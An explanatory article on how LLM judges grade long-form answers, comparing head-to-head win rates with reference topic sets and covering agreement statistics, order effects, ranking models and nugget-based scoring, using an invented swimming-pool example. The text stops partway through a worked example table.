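# Judging long AI answers head to head or against a reference topic set: cost, reliability and bias

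## The two ways of judging long answers

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess text, usually another model's output. Developers rely on LLM judges to grade explanations, summaries and research reports, which can't be graded with an answer key. The two main methods are head-to-head judging and reference-based scoring. In head-to-head judging, the judge reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In reference-based scoring, the judge checks a single answer against material fixed in advance, such as a list of points a good answer should cover.

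### Why long answers are hard to grade

A long-form answer runs from a paragraph to many pages and has no single correct wording. Consider an invented question about an invented town: "Why did Eastmere close its outdoor swimming pool, and what happened afterwards?" One system returns a concise answer of 46 words:

> The filtration plant was leaking, and repairs would have cost more than the council's yearly leisure budget, so Eastmere closed the pool. Swimming lessons moved to a school in the next town and enrolment fell by a third. The council later sold the site for housing.

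Another system returns a padded answer of 118 words:

> Eastmere's outdoor swimming pool closed mainly because its filtration plant was leaking and the council could not afford the repairs from its leisure budget. Swimming lessons had to move to a school in the next town, which was less convenient for families.

The concise answer makes five points: the leak, the cost, the move of the lessons, the fall in enrolment and the sale of the site. The padded answer makes only the first three, in more than twice as many words, and adds a remark about convenience that we will assume has no basis in the town's records. Some readers would still prefer it because it sets the scene and reads smoothly.

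The quality of a long answer has more than one dimension. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, had people rate correctness and informativeness separately, since an answer can be free of errors and still leave out much of what matters. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, list further requirements for longer documents, namely overall organisation, consistency between sections, and coverage and depth across subtopics. The outputs in their benchmark average about 9,250 tokens (word fragments), compared with a few hundred in most earlier tests of LLM judges.

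Older automatic metrics avoid the problem by counting shared words. ROUGE-L, a common one, measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both an answer and a reference text. If the reference is "enrolment fell by a third", the false sentence "enrolment rose by a third" shares four of its five words, while the true sentence "one pupil in three stopped coming" shares none.

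How closely ROUGE-L matches human ratings depends on the type of question. Xian and colleagues found correlations of 0.44 to 0.75 between the two for seven models answering factual questions drawn from Wikipedia pages. On open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.29. An earlier comparison, *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), found that every automatic metric it tested fell well short of human agreement, which it put at about 0.80. Simply preferring the longer answer did comparatively well, which reflects the weakness of the metrics more than the merits of length.

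### Head-to-head, pointwise and reference-based judging

In head-to-head judging, also called pairwise judging, a judge sees a question and two answers in one prompt and picks the better answer, usually with the option of a tie. Over many questions this gives a win rate, the share of comparisons a system wins, with a tie usually counted as half a win. The result is purely relative, so the concise Eastmere answer could beat the padded one even if both were bad.

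In pointwise scoring, the judge reads a single answer and gives it a score. Under a typical prompt, printed in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gives a whole number from 0 to 100 after considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. The prompt includes no description of what a complete answer would contain, so a judge that knows nothing about Eastmere cannot notice that the padded answer omits the sale of the site.

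Reference-based scoring is pointwise scoring that fills that gap by including in the prompt a model answer or a reference topic set, which is a list of the points a good answer should cover. For Eastmere, the list would contain the five points above, and the judge would decide whether the answer includes each one. *ASTRA-QA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 869 questions built on this principle.

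So there are two separate choices, how many answers the judge sees and whether it has a reference, and they give four combinations.

| Protocol | Answers in the prompt | Reference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head judging | Two | None | A winner or a tie |
| Head-to-head judging with a reference | Two | Model answer | A winner or a tie |
| Pointwise scoring without a reference | One | None | A score on a scale |
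| Reference-based scoring | One | Topic set or model answer | Points covered, or a score against the model answer |

Head-to-head judging with a reference is less common, but *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tests two versions of it. In one, the judge picks the output closer to the reference in quality and content. In the other, it chooses mainly by how closely each output resembles the reference.

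Papers use these labels inconsistently, most often blurring the distinction between the two kinds of single-answer scoring. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes its task as pointwise, although its judge grades each student's solution against a reference answer. The survey of methods by Xian and colleagues lists G-Eval, a widely used prompting method for LLM judges, among reference-free evaluators, while *ASTRA-QA* places it under reference-guided evaluation.

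*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared pointwise and pairwise judging without a reference, so its results don't apply to a judge that has a topic set. With GPT-4o as judge, pairwise ranking picked the preferred response 90.5% of the time on RewardBench, a set of labelled response pairs, against 88.0% for pointwise scores. Smaller judges often did better with pointwise scoring. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also favours pairwise judging, but it states that the generic pointwise rubric it tested is a worst case and does not represent single-answer scoring in general.

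Adding a reference can alone change the results a great deal. Chen and colleagues ran the same judges with and without one. On a pointwise task that asks whether a long piece of reasoning reaches the correct final answer, the model Qwen3-Max matched the expert labels 53% of the time without a reference and 83% with one. A reference is especially useful on this task because it nearly settles whether the final answer is correct. On long research reports, also scored pointwise, the same judge improved only from 43% to 48%.

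### Where the protocols come from

Grading against a list of points is much older than LLM judges. Voorhees's *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* describes a pilot at NIST, the US standards institute, in which human assessors graded eight systems on 25 questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". For each question, an assessor listed "nuggets", which are facts specific enough that the assessor can decide whether a response contains them. The assessor then marked as vital the nuggets that a good answer had to include. The list for "Who is Christopher Reeve?" had six nuggets, three of them vital. The example response contained two of the three vital nuggets, so its recall was 2/3.

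Recall alone is not enough, because a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection. Precision, the share of an answer's facts that are on the list, would correct for this, but assessors found it unworkable to count every fact in a response. Voorhees therefore used length as a crude substitute, allowing 100 characters for each nugget found and penalizing any length beyond that. The penalty was meant to lower the scores of padded responses like the Eastmere answer.

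The method then moved into the 2003 question-answering track of TREC, NIST's series of shared evaluations for search systems. NIST's *Proceedings* list definition questions as one of three question types in that year's main task. Two decades later, in *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) kept the two steps, writing the nuggets and checking answers for them, but used a language model for both.

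The vocabulary for LLM judges dates from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and described three types of judge: pairwise comparison, single answer grading and reference-guided grading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the same three. Later work sometimes presents them as alternatives, but the 2023 paper noted that they can be combined. The trade-offs it described also still apply. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift more when the judge model changes. The paper also found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, which did much to make LLM judging accepted.

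Head-to-head judging became the usual practice in research on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection for material relevant to a question and gives it to a language model, which writes the answer. In *From Local to Global*, Edge, Trinh and colleagues (2024) presented GraphRAG, a version that organises the collection into a graph and summarises its parts so that it can answer questions about the whole collection, such as what its main themes are. Such questions had no gold answers, so they had an LLM judge compare pairs of answers on comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment (how well an answer helps the reader reach an informed judgment). They added directness as a control, and plain RAG won on it, as they expected. On a set of podcast transcripts, the methods that drew on the whole collection, including GraphRAG, beat plain RAG on comprehensiveness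 in 72–83% of comparisons.

Later work used the same format. *FG-RAG* (2025) reports win rates of 68–82% over GraphRAG on comprehensiveness. These percentages cannot be compared directly with the earlier ones, because a win rate depends on the opponent.

### Measuring agreement

To know whether a judge is any good, researchers compare it with people, and three measures recur.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge and the human give the same verdict. If they pick the same winner in 8 of 10 pairs, accuracy is 80%. Accuracy can also be calculated from pointwise scores, which Chen and colleagues do by treating the answer with the higher score as the preferred one. Accuracy should be compared with the level expected by chance. Zheng and colleagues put that level at 50% when only wins and losses count and 33% when ties are a third option, so 60% can be weak without ties but respectable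 with them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose a person passes 8 of 10 answers. A judge that also passes 8, and agrees with the person on 8 of the 10, has *p* = 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. A judge that passes every answer also agrees with the person on 8 of 10, but chance agreement is then 0.80, so kappa is 0.

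In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), many models gave every response the same pointwise score, so every pair was a tie and kappa was 0. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports higher agreement. Its judge and human annotators had 86.7% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.71, while the humans had 88.9% and 0.76 with each other.

Correlation is a more lenient test. A judge that marks every answer one point too low correlates perfectly with human scores but never matches them. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges; 36 passed its threshold for correlation, and only 27 of those also reached its top tier on kappa.

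Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that the rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If a person ranks four systems P, Q, R, S and a judge ranks them P, R, Q, S, they agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order.

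The NIST pilot compared eight systems, which make 28 pairs. When two sets of assessors gave overall marks from 0 to 10, their rankings differed on four pairs, for a tau of 0.71. When they scored the same responses by nuggets, their rankings differed on only one pair, for a tau of 0.93. Eight systems is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the idea that a list of nuggets helps assessors agree.

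### Agreeing on answers and agreeing on systems

Accuracy and kappa usually measure answer-level agreement, which is whether the judge and the human reach the same verdict on an answer or a pair of answers. Tau usually measures system-level agreement, which is whether they rank the systems in the same order once the verdicts on all the questions are averaged. A judge can do badly on one kind of agreement and well on the other.

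Suppose system X gives the better answer to 70 of 100 questions and system Y to the other 30, and a judge gets 30 of the 100 verdicts wrong. If the errors fall at random, X loses about 21 of its wins and gains about 9 of Y's, so it still leads by about 58 to 42. If all 30 errors fall on questions that X should have won, perhaps because the judge is biased toward Y's longer answers, Y leads by 60 to 40. Answer-level accuracy is 70% in both cases, but averaging removes only random error, not a consistent bias.

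Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, give a second reason why rankings can be reliable despite poor verdicts. They argue that judges are inconsistent mostly on closely matched pairs, where a mistake has little effect on the overall ranking.

Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic nugget scores with scores from human assessors who had edited the nuggets and checked the answers by hand. The two sets of scores agreed much more closely on the ranking of systems over all questions (tau of 0.887) than on the ranking of answers to each question (average tau of 0.490). The researchers concluded that the automatic scores could replace human ones for comparing systems but were inadequate for finding out what went wrong in a particular answer.

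Model judges do not always rank systems as people do. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five current models re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Median kappa with the human votes was 0.22. Part of the disagreement comes from the study's design, because each comparison had only one user's vote and the sample excluded human ties while the judges could still declare them. These effects should matter less when the judgments are combined to rank systems, but tau with the human ranking of nine systems still ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 depending on the judge. This means that the judges ordered between two and 15 of the 36 system pairs differently from the voters. The chat responses were mostly far shorter than a research report, but the results show that a high tau for one judge is no evidence that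 another judge would agree with the voters.

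## Running a head-to-head comparison

A head-to-head evaluation needs a set of questions and one answer from each system to every question. The evaluator then chooses the criteria, writes the judge's prompt, has the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders, and turns the verdicts into a ranking. A different choice at any of these steps can change which system comes first.

### Choosing the criteria

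Edge and colleagues gave the judge one of four criteria at a time: comprehensiveness (how much detail an answer gives on all aspects of the question), diversity (how varied its perspectives and insights are), empowerment, and directness. Later papers on GraphRAG methods often keep the first three and add an overall winner, which the judge picks by weighing them.

The overall winner can hide large differences between criteria. *FG-RAG* reports that, on one dataset, its system won 64% of comparisons with GraphRAG on diversity but 78% overall. Wang and colleagues compared ArchRAG and RAPTOR, two RAG systems that arrange documents in a hierarchy. When the judge saw ArchRAG's answer first, ArchRAG won 76% of comparisons on diversity but 50% on comprehensiveness and 47% on empowerment. Anyone who reports an overall winner should therefore also report the result for each criterion.

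None of these criteria is directly about whether an answer is true. *RAG-QA Arena* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead uses helpfulness, truthfulness and completeness, with truthfulness as the primary criterion. The judge considers helpfulness only when truthfulness does not decide between the answers. In both papers the judge sees the question and the two answers but no source documents, so it can assess truth only from its own knowledge and from conflicts between the answers.

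### Writing the prompt

The prompt that Edge and colleagues used defines the criterion, gives the question and the two answers, and repeats the criterion at the end. The judge returns 1 or 2 for the better answer, or 0 if any differences are trivial, along with a short explanation. A shorter prompt of the same kind could read:

> Below are a question and two answers. Decide which answer is more comprehensive, meaning that it covers every part of the question in useful detail. Give no credit for repetition or irrelevant material. First explain your decision in two or three sentences. Then write 1 if Answer 1 is better, 2 if Answer 2 is better, or 0 if neither is clearly better.

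In this version the explanation comes before the verdict, unlike in the template by Edge and colleagues, where the explanation comes after the verdict and so cannot influence it.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to allow ties. Without them, the judge must pick a winner even when two answers are practically the same, which adds noise. Some judges rarely declare a tie even when they can. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* examined 3,662 pairs in which one answer was better according to the reference labels, but GPT-5 had given both the same pointwise score. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, with ties allowed, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs. Its accuracy was 78.5%, so most of these choices reflected a real difference.

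Ties are more common in other settings. In *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG*, Hossain and Sarıyüce (2026) compared ways of grouping documents for GraphRAG. Ties were typically below 10% when GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the answers, but reached 26% in some comparisons when GPT-5-mini wrote them. The researchers suggest that GPT-5-mini already knew much of the material, which made the answers harder to tell apart.

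The judge can also use a finer scale. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) used five verdicts: a clear win for either answer, a slight win for either answer, or a tie.

### Running both orders

A single run in one order can give absurd results. *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?* (2025) compared two sets of answers from the same system, and GPT-4o-mini gave a 90% win rate to the set whose answers were longer and came first.

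The usual remedy is an order swap, in which the evaluator runs each comparison twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time, and then converts the labels back. If the concise Eastmere answer is Answer 1 in the first run, it is Answer 2 in the second, so a verdict of "2" in the second run is a vote for it.

Han and colleagues and Hossain and Sarıyüce instead randomised the order of the answers. Over many questions, each system's answer appears first about equally often, and each comparison needs only one call. But randomising does not show which verdicts depend on the order.

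For the Eastmere pair, the concise answer should win on comprehensiveness because it adds the fall in enrolment and the sale of the site. A judge that knows nothing about the town can notice that the padded answer omits the sale, because the concise answer mentions it. If both omitted it, such a judge couldn't tell that anything was missing. The two answers are closer on diversity, because the padded one mentions how the change affected families. The verdicts in the table are invented but plausible.

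| Criterion | Winner when the concise answer is first | Winner when the padded answer is first | Concise answer's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Concise | Concise | 1 |
| Diversity | Concise | Padded | 0.5 |
| Empowerment | Concise | Tie | 0.75 |
| Directness | Concise | Concise | 1 |

The last column averages the two runs, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A stricter rule declares a winner only when both verdicts agree. Under that rule, empowerment is a tie and its score falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

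The same arithmetic works for a whole test set. Suppose systems A and B answer 100 questions, and the judge compares each pair of answers in both orders and must always pick a winner. A wins 62 comparisons when its answers come first and 48 when they come second. Its balanced win rate is (62 + 48) / 2 = 55%, and the order effect is 62 − 48 = 14 percentage points. An evaluator who ran only one order would have reported that A won comfortably or lost narrowly, depending on which order they chose.

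Suppose the evaluator counts a question as a tie whenever its two verdicts disagree. We can't tell from the totals of 62 and 48 how many ties this creates. At least 14 questions changed winner, but the number could be much higher because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Here are two possibilities.

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| A wins in both orders | 45 | 30 |
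| B wins in both orders | 35 | 20 |
| Verdicts disagree | 20 | 50 |
| A's win rate, counting ties as half | 55% | 55% |
| A's win rate, leaving out ties | 56% | 60% |
| A's win rate, counting ties as losses | 45% | 30% |

Counting ties as half a win always gives 55%, because A wins one of the two runs on every question where the verdicts disagree. Leaving out ties makes A look stronger in the second case, even though the judge was less consistent there. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how often the verdicts disagreed and how ties were counted.

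Verdicts can also change when the judge sees the same prompt again. Edge and colleagues ran each comparison five times and averaged the results, while Hossain and Sarıyüce took a majority vote over several judges and repeated runs. The two methods can give different results. An answer that wins two runs, loses one and ties two averages 60%, but a majority vote gives a tie because neither answer won most of the runs.

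### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest score is the win rate:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of comparisons

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that averages, over the questions, the probability the judge assigned to each answer's label. This reflects the judge's confidence, so a preference of 90% counts for more than one of 55%.

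With three or more systems, the evaluator has to combine several win rates into one ranking. The Bradley–Terry model does this by giving each system a strength *p*. The probability that system *i* beats system *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ)

Only the ratios between strengths matter. If A beats B in 55% of comparisons, A is 55/45 = 1.22 times as strong as B. If B beats a third system, C, in 60%, B is 1.5 times as strong as C. A should then be 1.22 × 1.5 = 1.83 times as strong as C, and should beat it in about 65% of comparisons (1.83 / 2.83).

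Suppose A actually beats C in only 50% of comparisons. No set of strengths can reproduce all three results, so the usual method picks the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With these strengths, each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. With 100 comparisons per pair, A has 55 + 50 = 105 wins, B has 45 + 60 = 105 and C has 50 + 40 = 90. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0.82 fit these totals. With these strengths, A and B would each be expected to win half of their comparisons with each other and 55% of those with C. A and B tie for first place, although A won more of their direct comparisons.

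Elo ratings, which come from chess, use a similar formula but update the ratings after every comparison. In the version used by Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, the expected score of A against B is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

where *R*_A and *R*_B are the current ratings. A's rating then changes by 32 × (*S* − *E*), where *S* is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss.

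This makes the final ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose A and B both start at 1,500 and win one comparison each. If A wins first, its rating rises to 1,516 and then falls to about 1,498.5, which leaves B ahead. If B wins first, A finishes ahead. Bradley–Terry avoids this problem by using all the results at once, so it is the better choice when the evaluator already has a complete set of comparisons.

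### Round-robin and fixed-baseline designs

A round-robin design compares every system with every other. Wang and colleagues did this with 11 systems, which make 55 pairs, and ran each pair in both orders. A fixed-baseline design compares every system with the same baseline, so the number of pairs grows linearly with the number of systems.

RAG-QA Arena uses human-written answers as its fixed baseline. For most of its seven subject areas, annotators combined short extracts from source documents into one coherent answer to each question. Reviewers checked 10% of the answers in each batch and returned the whole batch if fewer than 90% of those were valid. The test set has about 16,000 questions.

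Han and colleagues had an LLM judge compare the answers of 11 models with the human answers. The best model, GPT-4o, won 36.9% of comparisons and tied about 4%. A win rate against human answers is easier to interpret than one against another model, because here it shows that the judge usually preferred the human answer to GPT-4o's.

How ties are counted can also change the ranking. Llama-3-70B won 21.7% of its comparisons and Command R+ won 21.1%, so Llama is ahead if ties don't count as wins. Counting ties as full wins puts Command R+ ahead, 25.8% to 25.2%, and counting them as half wins makes the two models equal.

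To check the ranking, Han and colleagues compared all 11 models with each other on 1,400 questions and calculated Elo ratings. The models came out in the same order as when ranked by wins against the human answers. This is encouraging, but it is not an independent test, because the Elo ratings also included the original comparisons with the human answers, which made up more than half of each model's total.

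Another weakness of a fixed baseline is that a question does not show which of two systems is better if both beat the baseline or both lose to it. This happens most often when the baseline is much stronger or weaker than both systems.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the effect by using each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on 750 questions and comparing the resulting rankings with a full round robin by the same judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranked model, with a tau of 0.96. The worst was o3, the strongest model, with a tau of 0.82. Because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the questions, comparisons with it on those questions couldn't show how the other models ranked against each other.

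The researchers recommend using a mid-ranked baseline for long leaderboards and comparing models directly when there are three or fewer. Many of the questions were about coding or mathematics, so the exact figures may not carry over to research reports, but the underlying problem applies to any kind of answer. It also affects RAG-QA Arena, where the human answers used as the baseline beat every model, though GPT-4o still won a substantial share of its comparisons.

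### When preferences form a cycle

Ranking is simplest when a judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. LLM judges sometimes prefer C to A instead, which creates a cycle with no clear winner.

A cycle can arise even if the judge makes no mistakes. The table applies numbers from an example in *TAME* (2026) to the three GraphRAG criteria.

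| Answer | Comprehensiveness | Diversity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the answer that wins more criteria wins each comparison, three answers with the same average score can form a cycle in which Q beats P, R beats Q and P beats R. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) distinguishes cycles of this kind from those caused by random errors. More comparisons can reduce the effect of random errors, but they will not remove a cycle that comes from the criteria.

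Xu and colleagues measured how often GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive across four groups of three models, using the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests. The rate was 4.0% for three models of very different quality and 8.5% for three closely matched ones. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, it was 21–23% for all four groups. These figures also include milder contradictions, such as rating A and B equal, and B and C equal, but preferring A to C. When the researchers stopped treating near-even preferences as ties, GPT-4-Turbo's rate fell to between 0.2% and 2.9%.

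Cycles may be more common on long answers. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long-form answers, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

The procedure also affects how often preferences are non-transitive. Compared with random order, running both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive preferences by 17–44%. Asking it to reason before its verdict raised the number of instructions with non-transitive preferences from 68 to 153 on the closely matched models, even though the verdicts depended less on the order of the answers. With the option of a tie added to this prompt, the number was 144. The number nearly doubled, from 47 to 92, when the researchers did not treat near-even preferences as ties.

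Averaging over many questions removes most cycles. Xu and colleagues found none among the overall win rates of 20 models when they ran both orders twice, but at least one when they used a single call in random order. Even without cycles, the win rates did not exactly match the Bradley–Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of comparisons against GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

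Inconsistencies like this can make a fixed baseline misleading. In the earlier example, A beats B in 55% of comparisons, B beats C in 60%, and A and C are evenly matched. If C is the baseline, B scores 60% and A scores 50%, so B ranks above A despite losing to it directly. If A is the baseline, C scores 50% and B scores 45%, so C ranks above B despite losing to it directly. An evaluator who used only one baseline would not detect the inconsistency.

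Xu and colleagues ranked their 20 models repeatedly, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking. On average, 61% of the models held the same position in any two rankings. Non-transitivity is probably not the only cause of these differences. Models with similar win rates can also swap places by chance, and a very strong or very weak baseline separates the other models poorly.

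A round robin with Bradley–Terry scores matched human preferences somewhat better than AlpacaEval's fixed baseline did. Its tau with the Chatbot Arena ranking was 0.68, compared with 0.63 for AlpacaEval. Adjusting both methods for answer length raised these to 0.86 and 0.82.

The researchers also tested a tournament that matches each new model with opponents of similar strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five pairings instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from a full round robin. But a Swiss tournament, which pairs entries with similar records, did poorly when Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 conference papers from their abstracts. Its rankings had a correlation of only 0.08 with reviewers' scores, compared with 0.41 for Elo.

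A round robin also lets you count the cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes Kendall and Smith's coefficient of consistency. If there are no ties, it is 1 minus the ratio of three-way cycles to the maximum possible. Five systems can form at most five such cycles, so a judge that produces one has a coefficient of 0.8. If the systems in a cycle are close in quality, forcing them into an order may be pointless. *BlitzRank* (2026) puts them in a single tied tier and ranks the tiers.

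## Building a reference topic set and scoring against it

To build a reference topic set, the evaluator chooses source material, turns it into a list of topics, and removes duplicates and unsupported entries. A judge then checks each answer against the list, and a formula converts the matches into a score. Because the judge uses the same list for every system, an arbitrary choice in building it can change the whole ranking.

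### How ASTRA-QA builds its topic sets

For ASTRA-QA, Wang and colleagues took many of the topics from text that people had already written for other purposes. They collected more than 700 academic papers and 1,500 news articles, and over 4,700 comments and labels describing them. For conference papers, the comments came from peer reviews, which summarise a paper and list its strengths and weaknesses. Other sources included subject tags, survey paper passages comparing several methods, and news article metadata.

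GPT-4o then drafted questions and topic sets from the documents and this descriptive material. The instructions depended on the type of question. For a summary of one paper, GPT-4o had to list more than ten technical terms or key phrases from the reviews and leave out generic praise. For a comparison, it had to list three to ten keywords for each thing compared. The topic sets average about 17 topics.

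The researchers then looked for missing topics. For each question, they retrieved five similar questions and treated their topics as candidates. GPT-4o read the original question, the evidence and the matching comment, and decided whether each candidate belonged in the answer. Accepted candidates went into the topic set, while those that sounded plausible but lacked support went into what the researchers call a hallucination set. GPT-4o then merged topics that meant the same thing, and a manual review removed low-quality questions.

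Suppose a question similar to the Eastmere one is about a pool in another town, where the council plans to build a replacement. "The council plans a new pool" then becomes a candidate topic for Eastmere. If Eastmere's records don't support it, it goes on the unsupported list, and the judge can catch an answer that confuses the two towns. But the list doesn't help the judge catch an invented claim that nobody anticipated, such as one that the mayor resigned. Most ASTRA-QA questions have zero to three unsupported topics, and Wang and colleagues warn that the scores don't fully test factual accuracy.

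### Nuggets written by models and people

Most questions don't come with peer reviews or tags. AutoNuggetizer, the system that Pradeep and colleagues built, works directly from documents relevant to the question. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the documents in stages and updates a list of nuggets as it goes. Each nugget has 1 to 12 words, and the list can have at most 30, in order of importance.
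2. GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital", in the same sense as in the NIST pilot, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. The system keeps the top 20.
3. GPT-4o reads an answer and decides whether it supports each nugget fully, partially or not at all. It checks up to ten nuggets per call.

One test question was how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The table paraphrases five of the nuggets and gives the verdicts on one answer.

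| Nugget | Importance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers captured people and sold them to Europeans | Vital | Supported |
| Rulers fought wars to capture more people | Vital | Not supported |
| Rulers traded people for firearms | Vital | Partially supported |
| The rulers' part was essential to the scale of the trade | Vital | Supported |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | Okay | Partially supported |

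The main score counts only vital nuggets with full support, so on these five nuggets the answer gets 2/4, or 0.50. A second score treats all nuggets alike and gives 2/5, or 0.40. Both scores measure only recall. However, the organisers limited answers to 400 words, which restricts how much a system can gain by padding.

People can do part of this work. NIST assessors spent about an hour per question editing GPT-4o's draft nuggets and about two and a half hours writing a list from scratch. Their lists averaged about 14 nuggets, while the fully automatic lists for the same questions averaged about 18. The assessors labelled about 60% of nuggets vital, compared with 66–70% for GPT-4o.

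When a model generates the list of nuggets, the results depend heavily on the source material it is given. *Can Large Language Models Accurately Generate Answer Keys for Health-related Questions?* (Bartles, Gupta and Demner-Fushman, 2025) compared nuggets from 17 models with 498 that experts had extracted from 40 reference answers. The best F1 was about 35% when a model saw only the question, 34% when it also saw relevant documents, and 76% when it saw the reference answer. This comparison favours models that saw the reference answer, because the experts had worked from the same text. A model could also lose credit for a correct nugget that the reference answer omitted.

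A topic list can differ from an expert's and still rank systems well. In *Too Many Questions*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026) found that nuggets written from the question alone reproduced official NIST rankings surprisingly well in two of three TREC evaluations. They suggest that the test questions may have been too easy for modern models.

If no documents are available, the evaluator can extract nuggets from the answers. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, ran AutoNuggetizer on about 5,100 comparisons from Search Arena, a site where users vote between two AI systems that search the web. They gave it both retrieved web pages and the two answers, partly because some pages were missing or unreadable, and it produced about 12.5 nuggets per question. A reference built this way is not independent of the answers, so a false statement in one answer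 could become a nugget and earn that answer credit.

Dietz, in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, divides the work differently. A person reads anonymous answers in random order, highlights important passages or takes notes, and assigns each point to one of three categories:

- Must have: an answer without this information is unacceptable.
- Should have: the information is important or useful, but an answer can do without it.
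- Avoid: the information is wrong, off-topic or otherwise undesirable.

The model rewrites these notes in a consistent form and later matches them to answers, but it isn't allowed to propose its own nuggets. Dietz argues that people who review a model's suggestions tend to approve them without much thought, so they should form their own view first. The tool is a prototype, and the paper doesn't test whether its nuggets are better than edited drafts.

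"Avoid" nuggets serve the same purpose as ASTRA-QA's unsupported topics, but they can cover more kinds of error. A person can add any mistake they notice in the answers, whereas ASTRA-QA's list contains only topics that came up in similar questions.

### From an answer to a score

To score an answer, ASTRA-QA's judge has to work out which topics the answer contains and which of them match the reference. GPT-5.1 does both at once. It sees the question, the answer, the topic set and the unsupported topics. A prompt along these lines would do the same job:

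> List every distinct topic in the answer. If a topic means the same as an entry on the reference list or the list of common errors, copy that entry's wording. If it matches neither list, give it a short label of your own. Combine repeated topics. Be strict, and do not treat a related topic as a match.

The copied wording makes the matches easy to count. Wang and colleagues then calculate three scores:

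topic precision = stated topics that match the reference / all topics stated

topic recall = reference topics covered / all reference topics

topic F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower one.

The unsupported topics have two scores of their own:

topic-level score = unsupported topics stated / all unsupported topics on the list

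response-level score = 1 if the answer states any unsupported topic, and 0 otherwise

Lower is better for both. If a question has no unsupported topics, both scores are 0 by definition, so a score of 0 can mean that the answer passed the check or that there was nothing to check. Only four of ASTRA-QA's 150 enumeration questions, which ask for a list of items on a theme, have any unsupported topics. ArchRAG's published topic-level average on these enumeration questions is 33.3%. That would be impossible if the other 146 counted as zero, so the average seems to cover only the four questions.

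### A worked example

Suppose the two systems write longer answers to the Eastmere question, and someone who knows the town's records extends the reference set from five topics to ten.

| Reference topic | Concise answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| The filtration plant was leaking | Yes | Yes |
| Repairs would have cost more than the yearly leisure budget | Yes | Yes |
| Swimming lessons moved to a school in the next town | Yes | Yes |
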